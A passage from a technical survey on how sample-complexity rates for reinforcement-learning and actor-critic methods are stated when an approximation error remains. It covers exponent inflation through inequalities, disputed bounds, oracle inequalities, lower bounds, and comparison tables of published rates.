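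In big-O notation, the right-hand side is O(1/T^N) + O(E0). The first term falls below ε after a number of samples proportional to ε^(−1/N), and N can be any whole number. The same algorithm can therefore seem to have a sample complexity of 1/ε, 1/√ε or even ε^(−1/100). Khodadadian and colleagues stress that the derivation is correct and that only this interpretation of it is misleading.

### Fewer samples for a larger error

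Suppose E0 = 0.01 and the permitted excess is 0.001. The last column gives the number of samples after which the original bound, 1/T + 0.01, guarantees the same total error.

| N | Bound | Samples for an excess of 0.001 | Total error | Samples by the original bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/T + 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.0110 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 50/T² + 0.015 | 224 | 0.0160 | 167 |
| 3 | 3,333/T³ + 0.0167 | 150 | 0.0177 | 131 |
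| 10 | 10¹⁷/T¹⁰ + 0.019 | 100 | 0.0200 | 100 |

The number of samples falls from 1,000 to 224 only because the permitted error rises from 0.011 to 0.016. The original bound already guarantees an error of at most 0.016 after 167 samples. No other N improves on the original bound either, because every new bound is at least as large at every T. The bounds are equal only at T = 1/E0 = 100, where all give 0.02.

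The high powers look most impressive when the excess is tiny, which is where they are least useful. The exponent measures how quickly a bound approaches its own constant, and the constant in the version with N = 2 is 50 per cent larger than in the original bound. For an excess of one in a million, the original bound requires a million samples and the version with N = 2 requires 7,072. But those 7,072 samples guarantee an error of at most 0.015001, which the original bound guarantees after 200.

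One can even go beyond powers of T. Since e^(−x) ≥ 1 − x, it follows that 1/T ≤ e^(−E0·T) + E0 for every T ≥ 1, and hence

error ≤ e^(−E0·T) + 2E0.

The algorithm now seems to converge exponentially, needing log(1/ε)/E0 samples for an excess of ε. An excess of one millionth takes 1,382 samples. The total error is then 0.020001, which the original bound guarantees after 100 samples.

### A target that does not depend on ε

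There is a shorter way to see the problem, without any inequality between means. Suppose the target is C × E0 for some fixed C above 1. The original bound meets it as soon as

T ≥ 1/((C − 1)E0).

With E0 = 0.01, this is 100 samples for C = 2, 200 for C = 1.5 and 1,000 for C = 1.1. These counts do not depend on the excess ε. If a theorem guarantees an error of ε + O(E0) and does not specify the constant in the O, one fixed number of samples is enough for every ε. "Order 1/ε", "order 1/√ε" and "a constant" are then all valid upper bounds for the same algorithm, so the exponent does not measure how the number of samples it needs grows as ε shrinks.

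The same goes for any f(T) that tends to zero. If the first term were 1/ln T, reaching 2E0 would take e¹⁰⁰ samples, or about 10⁴³. That is too many to collect in practice, but the number still doesn't depend on ε.

The case that matters most for the benchmark is

error ≤ 1/√T + E0,

because a rate of 1/√T corresponds to 1/ε² samples. With two numbers, the inequality gives 1/√T ≤ 1/(2aT) + a/2, which turns ε⁻² into ε⁻¹. With N numbers the apparent rate is ε^(−2/N). For E0 = 0.01 and an excess of 0.001, the results are as follows.

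| N | Bound | Samples for an excess of 0.001 | Total error | Samples by the original bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/√T + 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 0.0110 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 50/T + 0.015 | 50,000 | 0.0160 | 27,778 |
| 4 | 250,000/T² + 0.0175 | 15,812 | 0.0185 | 13,841 |

Reaching an error of C × E0 takes 1/((C − 1)²E0²) samples, or 10,000 when C = 2 and E0 = 0.01. The original exponent now describes how the number of samples grows as E0 shrinks, which is like 1/E0 for the first bound and 1/E0² for the second.

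### A factor that grows as E0 shrinks

The notation O(1/T^N) omits the factor 1/(N E0^(N−1)). For N = 3, this factor is about 3,300 at E0 = 0.01, 33 million at E0 = 0.0001 and 330 billion at E0 = 0.000001. It can be treated as a constant when only T varies. But E0 depends on choices such as the family of functions, and using a richer family to reduce E0 increases the factor, which grows without bound as E0 approaches zero.

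If the constants cannot depend on E0, the manipulation is impossible, because it would require fixed numbers c and C with 1/T ≤ c/T^N + C × E0 for all T and all positive E0. Letting E0 go to zero leaves 1/T ≤ c/T^N, which is false for large T whenever N is 2 or more.

Chen, Khodadadian and Maguluri suggest testing a bound by setting E0 to zero, as when the critic uses a table, and checking whether the bound still makes sense. The manipulated bound becomes infinite. Their own bound passes because, without approximation error, it reduces to the earlier result for tables without truncation.

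A small mismatch in their paper also shows how much the constant matters. Their main theorem has the approximation term 4ξ/(1−γ)² from the previous section, but the corollary that gives the sample complexity allows only 3ξ/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.9, these terms are 400ξ and 300ξ, so the theorem does not imply the corollary when the allowed excess over 300ξ is below 100ξ, however many samples the learner draws. The mismatch is probably a misprint.

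Suppose instead that E0 is zero and the user can choose any value of a. The best choice for reducing the total error to ε is a = ε, which requires exactly 1/ε samples for every N, so the apparent gain disappears.

### Why the minimax lower bound still holds

An exponent below 2 seems to contradict the lower bound of order SA/((1−γ)³ε²). With 1,000 state-action pairs and γ = 0.9, that expression is 1 million/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, a method that attains it has an error of at most 1,000/√T. This bound has no lasting error, but it remains true if someone adds 0.1 to it. Applying the inequality with a = 0.1 then gives

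error ≤ 5,000,000/T + 0.15.

The method takes 5 billion samples to reach an excess of 0.001. The ε in the lower bound is the total loss, which here is 0.151, and the benchmark for that loss is only about 44 million samples. The method therefore takes more than a hundred times as many samples as the benchmark. Reducing the excess further hardly changes this benchmark, because the total loss never falls below 0.15. The method seems to beat the lower bound by a factor of 200 only when ε is wrongly set to the excess of 0.001, which gives a benchmark of a trillion samples.

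When E0 comes from a limited family of functions, each hard MDP in the lower-bound proof falls into one of two cases. If the family represents everything the algorithm needs, E0 is zero and the factor in front of 1/T^N is infinite. Otherwise, E0 is positive and the total error in the guarantee cannot go to zero. Neither case yields an arbitrarily good policy from fewer samples than the lower bound requires.

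### The dispute over two actor-critic papers

Khodadadian and colleagues argue that two 2020 papers by Xu, Wang and Liang make this trade implicitly, through a parameter λ. One adds λ to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix and reports order 1/ε² samples for natural actor-critic. The other, *Non-asymptotic Convergence Analysis of Two Time-scale (Natural) Actor-Critic Algorithms*, analyzes algorithms that update the actor and the critic at the same time, with the actor's step size shrinking faster. It reports order ε^(−2.5) samples for plain actor-critic to reach an approximate stationary point and order ε⁻⁴ for natural actor-critic to reach an approximate global optimum, up to logarithms.

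In this two time-scale method, λ is the weight of a penalty on the squared size of the critic's parameters. The algorithm also keeps those parameters within a ball whose radius is of order 1/((1−γ)λ). According to Khodadadian and colleagues, the proofs contain the square of this radius in a term that shrinks with T, and λ itself in the constant term, while the theorems in the main text do not show the first dependence. The bound then has the form

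error ≤ 1/(λ²T^p) + λ,

up to factors that do not matter here, so λ plays the same part as a.

Halving λ halves the constant error term but quadruples the shrinking term. Bringing the shrinking term back to its previous size takes 32 times as many samples if the rate is ε^(−2.5) and 256 times as many if it is ε^(−4). If λ has to shrink in proportion to ε and the step sizes follow the same schedule, the rates become ε^(−7.5) and ε^(−12).

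Khodadadian and colleagues show the consequence of such readings by applying the same logic to their own theorem. If they truncate the importance weights and accept an error of twice the truncation error E3, they too can claim a sample complexity of ε^(−1/N) for any N. With a truncation level of 2.5 in their experiment, the accepted error would be about 13,300. The largest possible loss is 10, so every policy meets that target without any data.

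The proof in the Fisher matrix paper shows the trade even more directly than the role of λ does. Each actor update averages over B samples, and the sampling noise adds a term of order 1/√B to the loss. Pushing this term below ε takes B of order 1/ε², so order 1/ε updates would need order 1/ε³ samples in total. The detailed theorem in the appendix avoids this by requiring only that the noise be small compared with ζ, the critic's mean squared approximation error, which is a requirement on B that does not involve ε. The theorem treats the critic's estimation error the same way.

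The constant term √ζ/λ then absorbs both errors, and its coefficient rises from 15 to 16. The remaining noise terms are of order 1/B, so B of order 1/ε is enough and the total falls to 1/ε². Increasing the coefficient by 7 per cent has therefore removed a factor of 1/ε from the total. This is the fixed target C × E0 again, with C only slightly above 1.

With the paper's choice λ = √ζ, the theorem also requires more samples as the approximation error ζ shrinks. The number is at least of order 1/(ε²ζ³), so a critic with a tenth of the approximation error would need a thousand times as many samples. For a tabular critic, ζ is zero and the number is infinite. A positive λ makes the number finite but leaves a constant error. Khodadadian and colleagues point out that no choice of λ therefore gives convergence to the optimum.

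Xu and colleagues revised the rate from 1/ε² to 1/ε³ in the main text of the current version. The third version of their paper gives 1/ε² in the comparison table and the main theorem, but the last lines of its proof make every sampling term smaller than ε and obtain 1/ε³, with a separate term of order λ. It is unclear whether the criticism prompted the change, since the slower rate was already in the earlier proof. Xu and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

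The two papers give some grounds for defending their use of λ, which serves a purpose in the algorithms besides improving an exponent. In one, it keeps the estimated Fisher matrix from being singular, and in the other, it gives the critic's problem a unique solution. Xu and colleagues describe such a condition as typical in this literature and note that λ can be arbitrarily small.

They also disclose that an error remains. A footnote to the comparison table in the Fisher-matrix paper defines sample complexity as the number of samples needed for an accuracy of "ε + error", and the main theorem lists the error terms. Khodadadian and colleagues use the same convention when they tabulate other people's results with function approximation. Their criticism does not affect the Fisher-matrix paper's 1/ε² rate for plain actor-critic, because that bound, on the squared gradient norm, contains no λ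 and still makes sense when ζ is zero.

These points are a better answer to the charge of concealing the error than to the objection about the exponent. The abstract uses the phrase "ε-accurate globally optimal point" without mentioning any remaining error. The main theorem shows that a smaller λ reduces one of the constant terms, but not how many more samples this requires. λ can be arbitrarily small, but it has to stay fixed for the stated rate to hold.

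Khodadadian and colleagues raise two further objections. The first is that both papers rely on restarts, although they seem to use a single continuous run. With probability 1−γ, the next state is drawn from the starting distribution instead of the environment's ordinary transitions, which at γ = 0.9 means a restart about every ten such steps. This matters to anyone who cannot reset the environment, but it does not affect the exponent.

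The second concerns the assumption that the derivatives of log π(a | s) with respect to the policy's parameters are bounded. In the tabular case, they argue, this forces every action's probability to stay above a fixed minimum, so the policy can never approach a deterministic optimum. That is true if the parameters are the probabilities themselves, because the derivative is then 1/π(a | s), but not if the policy is a softmax. A softmax policy makes each probability proportional to the exponential of a parameter, so the derivatives stay bounded even when a probability is close to zero.

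For softmax policies, however, the difficulty returns in the term of order λ. A lemma in the Fisher-matrix paper bounds the change that regularisation makes to the actor's ideal update by a constant times λ. That constant depends on the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix over all policies in the class. In the earlier one-state problem, where the policy takes the better action with probability p, the matrix is the single number p(1−p), which can be arbitrarily close to zero. Regularisation with λ = 0.001 shrinks the update from 10 to 5 at p = 0.001, and to 0.01 at p = 0.000001. No finite constant works for every p, so the lemma does not apply to this class unless something else keeps p away from 0 and 1.

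## How to state sample complexity when an error remains

Users of a method need to know how much data to collect even when some error will remain. Khodadadian and colleagues suggest two ways to count the samples. One holds the remaining error, E0, at its original value. The other counts the samples needed to solve a modified problem exactly, and separately bounds how far that solution is from the true one. Authors can also publish the bound with all its constants and check its value when E0 is zero.

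### One number for two states

Suppose the operator wants to evaluate the policy "run fast, repair when broken" at γ = 0.9 but can store only one number, w, for both states. The true values are 6.90 for the working state and 6.21 for the broken one. Under this policy the machine works two-thirds of the time, and the operator draws T independent samples in those proportions. If error is measured as the root mean square weighted by the same proportions, the best w is 6.67, with an error of 0.33.

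Temporal-difference learning solves for a w that satisfies the Bellman equation on average. Here the equation is w = average reward + 0.9w, so w is ten times the average reward. The estimate converges to 6.67, which happens to be the best value of w, with sampling noise of about 4.7/√T.

In general the limit is not the best approximation, so a proof has to bound the difference. Let V be the true values, V̄ the closest member of the family and W the algorithm's limit. A Bellman update followed by a projection back onto the family shrinks distances by at least a factor of γ, so V̄ and W are at most γ‖V − W‖ apart. By the triangle inequality,

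‖V − W‖ ≤ ‖V − V̄‖ + γ‖V − W‖,

and the error of W is at most 1/(1−γ) times the smallest possible error. But V − V̄ is perpendicular to the family, so Pythagoras's theorem gives a sharper result:

‖V − W‖² ≤ ‖V − V̄‖² + γ²‖V − W‖².

The factor is now 1/√(1−γ²). Chen, Khodadadian and Maguluri use the same argument for their critic.

| Source of the coefficient | Coefficient at γ = 0.9 | Remaining error |
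|---|---|---|
| Triangle inequality | 10 | 3.25 |
| Pythagoras's theorem | 2.29 | 0.75 |
| The algorithm's actual limit | 1 | 0.33 |

With the coefficient from Pythagoras's theorem, the bound is

error ≤ 4.7/√T + 0.75.

### Holding the coefficient fixed

Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.75 + ε takes about 22/ε² samples, or about 2,200 when ε = 0.1. Requiring the constant to stay at 0.75 prevents the trade described in the previous section.

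The objection is that 0.75 comes from a proof. A proof that used the triangle inequality would give the same 2,200 samples, but for a total error of 3.35 instead of 0.85. The actual error falls below 0.85 after 37 samples.

Using the algorithm's true limit as E0 would avoid this, though the limit is usually unknown. Even then the exponent can mislead. In the example the two errors are perpendicular, so their squares add up:

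error² = 0.33² + 22/T.

Getting within ε of the limit takes about 22/(0.65ε + ε²) samples. That is 3,400 for ε = 0.01 and 34,000 for ε = 0.001, so the number grows like 1/ε even though the constant is no larger. The 0.65 is twice the remaining error. If that error were zero, the number would again grow like 1/ε².

### Counting to the solution of a modified problem

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy took the other approach in their 1997 analysis of temporal-difference learning. The modified problem is to solve the projected Bellman equation, whose solution in the example is 6.67. Finding this solution to within ε takes about 22/ε² samples, and a separate inequality bounds its distance from the true values. Chen and Maguluri present their critic in the same way. Because the sampling bound contains no approximation error, its rate can't be improved by allowing that error to be larger.

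But the solution of the modified problem may be of little use. Suppose half of the operator's samples come from each state. The average reward is then 0.5 and the solution is 5, which is below both true values. The operator can estimate this solution to within 0.1 from about 2,500 samples, but the solution itself has an error of 1.59, while the best single number, 6.55, has an error of 0.34.

One of Chen and Maguluri's algorithms has a setting λ that ranges from no importance weighting (λ = 0) to full importance weighting (λ = 1). At λ = 0 the weights add no noise, but the critic evaluates the policy that collected the data. If the previous operator acted at random, the estimated value of the working state under "run slowly, repair when broken" converges to 6.39 instead of 8, even if the critic stores its values in a table.

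The modified problem can also depend on the algorithm's settings. With data from another policy, a one-step update followed by projection may enlarge errors. Chen, Khodadadian and Maguluri show that it multiplies them by at most γ/√κ, where κ is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair. For four equally common pairs and γ = 0.9, this bound is 1.8. Looking n steps ahead changes the bound to γⁿ/√κ, which in this example is below 1 from n = 7 onwards. But the solution generally depends on n, so sample counts for different values of n refer to different targets.

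### Publishing the whole bound

Authors can avoid choosing an excess ε by giving the number of samples as a function of the total error e. In the example, the number is 22/(e − 0.75)² for e above 0.75. Readers can then see that an error of 1.5 takes about 39 samples and that the bound doesn't guarantee an error of 0.7 with any number of samples.

*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) does state the coefficient. Its regret bound over K episodes of H steps each includes a misspecification term of HKε_BE/√λ₀, where ε_BE is the inherent Bellman error and λ₀ is a constant of the problem. Dividing by K gives an average loss per episode of Hε_BE/√λ₀, which does not shrink as K grows. The paper calls this bias unavoidable in general, but its argument only supports a loss of order ε_BE, without the factor H/√λ₀.

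The definition of E0 can also hide a constant. Chen, Khodadadian and Maguluri restate one of their bounds with a mean squared approximation error instead of the largest error. This multiplies the remaining term by 1/√λ, where λ is now the smallest probability of any state-action pair under any policy in the class. For 1,000 equally likely pairs, the factor is about 32. But their softmax policies can make an action's probability arbitrarily small, so the factor is infinite for the full class.

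The statement should also include any quantity that must be known in advance to run the algorithm. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) takes the size of the misspecification as an input and adds it to the bonuses that encourage exploration. Someone who doesn't know that size can't use the guarantee as it stands.

A complete bound still doesn't rank algorithms, because one method may need fewer samples for a large error and another for a small one. The constants also depend on the proof, even when they are published.

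### Setting the remaining error to zero

Setting E0 to zero, as with a table, also lets us compare a bound with the benchmark. If the bound then guarantees an ε-optimal policy from fewer samples than the benchmark, it must contain a mistake or apply to an easier problem. The actor-critic bound of Chen, Khodadadian and Maguluri is consistent with the benchmark, since its sample count grows as 1/ε³, faster than the benchmark's 1/ε².

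A tabular policy may violate the paper's assumptions, though. Khodadadian and colleagues argue this about the assumption that log π(a | s) has bounded derivatives. A bound that fails the check for this reason could still be correct for the policies it was meant for.

E0 can also be zero without a table, if a small number of features represents the action values of every policy in the class exactly. For this case, Chen, Khodadadian and Maguluri show that natural policy gradient with an exact critic loses at most

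log A/((1−γ)β(T+1)) + 1/((1−γ)²(T+1))

after T updates with step size β. At γ = 0.9 and β = log A this is 110/(T+1), so about 1,100 updates guarantee a loss of 0.1.

Passing the check does not show that a small positive E0 is harmless. In some problems, learning is easy with features that represent the values exactly, but even a slight error makes the features almost useless.

### Exact and non-exact oracle inequalities

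Statistical learning theory has long dealt with errors that remain. In agnostic classification, the model for the policy learning that Li studies, the learner must find a predictor whose error rate is at most ε above E*, the error rate of the best predictor in a given class. This remaining error depends on the class and the distribution, so no proof technique can change it.

Statisticians call such a guarantee an oracle inequality, because it compares the learner with an oracle that knows the best member of the class. The inequality is exact if E* has coefficient 1 and non-exact if the coefficient is larger. Non-exact inequalities can have faster rates for a legitimate reason. For a finite class of classifiers, choosing the one with the fewest mistakes on T examples gives, without constants and logarithms,

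error ≤ E* + √(E*/T) + 1/T.

The middle term is small when E* is small, because the observed frequency of a rare mistake varies little. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means gives √(E*/T) ≤ E*/2 + 1/(2T), and therefore

error ≤ 1.5E* + 1.5/T.

This is the same algebra as in the previous section, but the factor in front of 1/T no longer depends on the remaining error.

| E* | Samples for E* + 0.001 | Samples for 1.5E* + 0.001 |
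|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 0.01 | 11,900 | 1,500 |
| 0.1 | 102,000 | 1,500 |

The non-exact bound holds with the same constants for every E*, including zero, so "1.5/ε samples for an error of 1.5E* + ε" is a meaningful statement. Its usefulness depends on E*, since the extra error of 0.5E* hardly matters when E* is 0.0001 but does matter when E* is 0.2. Guillaume Lecué and Shahar Mendelson showed in 2012 that non-exact inequalities can have fast rates even where exact ones have only slower rates.

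### What unlimited data cannot fix

In reinforcement learning, a coefficient of 1 may be unattainable even with infinitely many samples. Suppose again that half of the operator's samples come from each state, and that the records contain only the reward and the single feature, which is the same for both states. A machine that breaks after every fast run has values of 5.26 and 4.74, so its best single number is 5, while the usual machine's is 6.55.

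Both machines produce the same data, a reward of 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so the operator has to give the same answer for both. The best compromise is 5.67. Its error is 2.7 times the smallest possible error on each machine, and any other answer has a larger error on one of them.

*The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* (Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári, 2023) calls this ratio the approximation factor and determines its best possible value in several settings, sometimes only up to constants. For root-mean-square error, the best factor is 1 if the data cover every state and the learner can tell the states apart, because the learner can estimate the true values and then look for the closest member of the family. If the data miss some states, or different states look alike, the best factor depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily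 large.

In most of these settings, a least-squares version of temporal-difference learning attains the best factor up to constants, so a large factor does not always mean the proof or the algorithm is poor. In ordinary linear regression, the special case γ = 0, least squares always attains a factor of 1 for this error measure.

### When small errors require exponentially many samples

With finite data, the remaining error can be larger still. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) describes a binary tree with H levels. The learner starts at the top and chooses left or right until it reaches the bottom, where one state has a reward of 1 and all others have 0. Even if the learner knows the tree's layout, it can only find the reward by trying the bottom states one after another, and with H = 20 there are 524,288 of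 them.

Du and colleagues construct features that predict state values linearly to within 0.1. They give each state a random vector of length 1. In high dimensions such vectors are nearly perpendicular, and about 10,500 dimensions are enough to keep the inner product of any two bottom states' vectors below 0.1 in size. With the rewarding state's vector as the weights, the predicted value is 1 for that state and at most 0.1 in size for the other bottom states, whose true value is 0. The same construction works at the other levels and for the values of every policy.

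The features are therefore accurate to within 0.1, but they don't reveal where the reward is. Writing d for the number of features and η for their largest error, Du and colleagues prove that finding a policy within 0.5 of the best takes at least order

min{S, 2^H, exp(dη²/16)}

runs through the tree. The requirement becomes exponential in H once η is of order √(H/d). If the features are exact for every policy, by contrast, a learner with a simulator needs only polynomially many samples.

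### The price of a polynomial number of samples

In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) asked how much error a learner has to accept to avoid this search. They first considered a problem without noise or sequential choice. The learner picks actions and sees their exact rewards, which are within η of some linear function of d features. For d = 1,000, their bounds give the following numbers.

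| Permitted loss | Number of actions to try |
|---|---|
| 2η | at least 18 trillion, for some features |
| 3η | at least 530,000, for some features |
| 5η | at least 74, for some features |
| 92η | at most about 7,750, for any features |

The search takes exponentially many trials when the permitted loss is well below η√d, but only slightly more than order d trials when the loss is of order η√d. Because the bounds have different constants, they don't settle how many trials are needed for losses between 5η and 92η.

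The factor √d comes from extrapolation. The learner measures the rewards of a small set of actions and fits a linear function to them. Each reward can deviate from the best linear function by up to η, and the prediction for any other action contains a weighted sum of these deviations. A theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz on experimental design ensures that some choice of actions keeps this sum below about η√(2d). The prediction has to be accurate for every action, since the learner might choose any of them. The factor does not appear in supervised learning, where the learner only needs a small average error on the distribution that supplied its data.

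For discounted MDPs, Lattimore and colleagues assume that d-dimensional features approximate the action values of every policy to within η. With a simulator, about d/((1−γ)⁴η²) samples are enough to find a policy with a loss of order η√d/(1−γ)², regardless of the number of states and actions. They believed that the factor 1/(1−γ)² could not be improved.

Weisz, György and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs*, removed one of the two factors of 1/(1−γ), for the loss from a given starting state. Their algorithm changes the action in a state only if the estimates show a clear improvement. If the current policy runs the machine slowly and the estimates are again 7.91 for slow and 7.93 for fast, a greedy update would switch to running fast. The new algorithm keeps the slow action, because the difference of 0.02 is less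 than twice the possible error of 0.09. The resulting loss is of order

(η + ω)√d/(1−γ)

after about d/((1−γ)⁴ω²) simulator calls, where the user chooses ω.

In this bound, the feature error η adds a fixed term, of order 0.1 for d = 100, γ = 0.9 and η = 0.001. Reducing the other term to ε takes about d²/((1−γ)⁶ε²) calls, whether or not η is zero.

Weisz and colleagues also prove a lower bound for small enough target losses α. Up to constants in the exponent and in front, the number of calls is at least the larger of

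exp(dη²/((1−γ)²α²)) and d²/((1−γ)³α²).

Because of the exponential term, no planner can get far below η√d/(1−γ) with a reasonable number of calls, so a better proof could not substantially reduce this coefficient. The other term matches the upper bound in its dependence on d and the target loss, but is smaller by three factors of the horizon (the paper's text gives two).

*Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) finds the same √d factor when the task is to identify every action whose mean reward is close to the best. Given an upper bound L on the misspecification, the learner can widen its confidence intervals by L√d and finish in as many rounds as with a perfectly linear model. The paper reports that no such improvement is possible when the misspecification is unknown. Once L exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem, the lower bound is the same as for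 a learner without features.

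## Policy gradient and actor-critic results measured against the benchmark

An actor-critic method can have E0 = 0 if the critic uses a table and the settings change with ε, and its rate is then directly comparable with the benchmark. For years, the best exponents of 1/ε for policy-based methods were well above the benchmark's 2. Several methods now match that exponent, but their bounds usually depend far more heavily than the benchmark on the horizon and on the number of states and actions.

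### Rounds times samples per round

Many analyses treat an actor-critic method as two nested loops, so the total number of samples is the number of policy updates, T, times the number of critic samples per update, K.

The rate of 1/ε³ for off-policy natural actor-critic is an example. Before bounding the critic's error in detail, Khodadadian and colleagues show that the loss is at most

log(eA)/((1−γ)²βT) + 4/(1−γ)² × (average critic error),

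where β is the actor's step size. The first term requires order 1/ε rounds, and the second requires a critic error of order ε and hence order 1/ε² samples per round. For a loss of 0.1 with γ = 0.9, β = 1 and two actions, splitting the error equally between the terms requires about 3,400 rounds and an average critic error of 0.000125, on values of up to 10.

The other exponents come from the same calculation. The number of rounds contributes 1/(1−γ)². The critic's noise enters the loss with a factor of 1/(1−γ)⁴. Two of these four powers come from the formula above, one from the scale of the values, and one from the critic's slow convergence. Offsetting this factor requires a step size proportional to (1−γ)⁸, and the critic then needs order 1/(1−γ)⁹ samples per round, which brings the total to 1/(1−γ)¹¹. Rarely visited pairs and large importance weights add a further factor of at least S³A⁵,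 with the minimum reached when the run visits all pairs equally often.

Khodadadian and colleagues point out that reusing the same samples in every round would reduce the total to K, or 1/ε², but their experiments suggest that the algorithm may then diverge. Their proof also wouldn't cover this version, because it assumes that the policy is fixed before the critic draws its samples.

### From ε⁻¹⁴ to ε⁻³

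The comparison table of Khodadadian and colleagues contains four rates for natural actor-critic methods, under different conditions.

| Samples | Representation | Data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε⁻¹⁴ | Function approximation | Needs restarts | Loss at most ε + E0 |
| ε⁻⁶ | Function approximation | Needs restarts | Loss at most ε + E0 |
| ε⁻⁴ | Table | One run, with added exploration | Loss at most ε |
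| ε⁻³ | Table | One run of a fixed behaviour policy | Loss at most ε |

The ε⁻⁶ rate comes from Agarwal, Kakade, Lee and Mahajan's work on policy gradient methods. The later ε⁻⁴ method uses a table and has no remaining error, so its rate is not an improvement on the same problem. The step from ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻³ is a fairer comparison. The ε⁻⁴ method learns from its own policy and has to add exploration, which slows it down, while the ε⁻³ method uses a fixed behaviour policy that keeps trying every action.

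The table also lists rates of ε⁻⁶ and ε⁻⁴ for plain actor-critic, but these are for a small squared gradient norm plus E0, not for a small loss. It leaves out the disputed rates of Xu, Wang and Liang.

### How the exponent fell to two

One way to save a factor of 1/ε is to make the outer loop converge geometrically. Choosing a very large β in the bound of Khodadadian and colleagues doesn't give this saving, even though it makes the first term vanish. The printed formula is valid only for β up to 1 + γ log A, because the preceding line of the proof contains the term 1/((1−γ)²T), which doesn't depend on β.

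Chen and Maguluri showed by a different argument that large steps do help. With a large step size β, natural policy gradient behaves almost like policy iteration, which switches to the greedy policy in every round. For example, suppose the two-state machine's operator starts by choosing both actions equally often. Running slowly is then worth 6.55 and running fast 6.23. One update with β = 1 raises the probability of running slowly from 0.5 to 0.58, while one with β = 20 raises it to 0.998.

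If β grows at least like 1/γ^(2t) over the rounds t, their bound on the largest gap between Q* and the last policy's action values is

γ^T × (initial gap) + 2γ^T/(1−γ)² + critic error,

where the last term is at most 2γ/(1−γ)² times the largest expected error in any round. At γ = 0.9, 80 rounds reduce the first two terms to 0.05, and halving that target takes only about seven more. The number of rounds is now of order log(1/ε)/(1−γ), so the total is 1/ε² up to logarithms. With linear features, an approximation error remains.

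Guanghui Lan reached the same exponent in 2021 with a regularised objective, for which the outer loop also converges geometrically. Gradually reducing the regularisation penalty removes the error it would otherwise leave. *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Yuan and colleagues obtained 1/ε² in 2023 for policies that are log-linear in a set of features.

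Another approach keeps many rounds but uses fewer samples in each. If the policy changes slowly, random errors partly cancel across rounds but systematic errors do not, so the critic can be noisy as long as its bias is small. Mondal and Aggarwal used an accelerated method to compute each natural-gradient step for general policies. Their algorithm takes order 1/ε rounds with order 1/ε samples each. Other work on general policies also reached 1/ε² through variance reduction.

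Li and colleagues extend this approach to policy mirror descent, a family of methods that includes natural policy gradient. In each round, their critic makes one update from a short batch of samples from a single run. Giving later samples more weight makes the bias from the batch's starting state shrink exponentially with the batch size, so a batch of order log(1/ε) is enough. With equal weights, the bias would shrink only in inverse proportion to the batch size, and the total number of samples would scale as 1/ε³.

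Single-loop methods update the actor and the critic together at every step, as practical implementations usually do. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (Kumar, Dahan and colleagues, 2026) lowered the exponent of 1/ε for such a method from 3 to 2. The method's critic averages its updates over time and corrects the average by evaluating each new sample with both the current and the previous estimates. It draws these samples from a buffer of recent data, because the states the policy visits change during learning. *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (Hamza and Chen, 2026) obtained the same exponent with data from one run of a fixed behaviour policy.

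| Approach | Rounds | Samples per round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed step size, accurate critic | 1/ε | 1/ε² |
| Growing step sizes | log(1/ε) | 1/ε² |
| Accelerated natural-gradient steps | 1/ε | 1/ε |
| Small policy changes, low-bias critic | 1/ε² | log(1/ε) |
| Single loop | 1/ε² | one or two |

The best rate Li and colleagues list for natural actor-critic with neural networks is still 1/ε³, and such bounds usually also include an approximation error.

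### Published rates side by side

The next table gives the exponents of 1/ε and 1/(1−γ) and the factor in S and A, omitting logarithms. Rates for methods that learn from a single run are for the best case, in which the run visits all state-action pairs equally often. A dash means that the stated rate omits that factor.

It also includes the method from *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (Jia and Lan, 2026), which combines a gradual policy update with value iteration and variance reduction. The rates for Lan, Xiao, and Johnson and colleagues are those Li and colleagues report.

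| Method | Error measure | Data | E0 | 1/ε | 1/(1−γ) | S and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in benchmark | Loss from every state | Simulator | None | 2 | 3 | SA |
| Jia and Lan | Loss of the final policy | Simulator | None | 2 | 3 | SA |
| Lan (2021) | Average loss over rounds | Simulator | None | 2 | 6 | SA |
| Xiao; Johnson and colleagues | Loss of the last policy | Simulator | None | 2 | 8 | — |
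| Li and colleagues | Average loss over rounds | One run | None | 2 | 6 | S²A⁴ |
| Khodadadian and colleagues | Average loss over rounds | One run | None after tuning | 3 | 11 | S³A⁵ |
| Hamza and Chen | Largest gap in Q, last policy | One run | None | 2 | 14 | S⁶A⁶ |
| Kumar and colleagues | Loss from random start states | Restarts | None | 2 | — | — |
| Chen and Maguluri | Largest gap in Q, last policy | Another policy's data | Approximation error | 2 | at least 5 | — |
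| Neural natural actor-critic | Loss | One run | Approximation error | 3 | — | — |

The "at least 5" for Chen and Maguluri includes only the powers from the number of rounds and from the factor that multiplies the critic's error. Evaluating a policy adds further powers.

Kumar and colleagues call their rate optimal, but their main theorem gives only the exponent of ε. It also assumes that the critic's expected update reduces its error at some minimum rate λ > 0, however unevenly the data cover the state-action pairs. This can't hold for a tabular critic, because if the critic is wrong about only one pair, the rate is at most that pair's share of the data, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. Hamza and Chen also object that exploration assumptions of this kind fail in the tabular case.

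### What the exponent of ε leaves out

An algorithm is minimax optimal only if its bound matches the lower bound in every parameter, not just in ε. The following table shows the values of four of the rates for 100 states, ten actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

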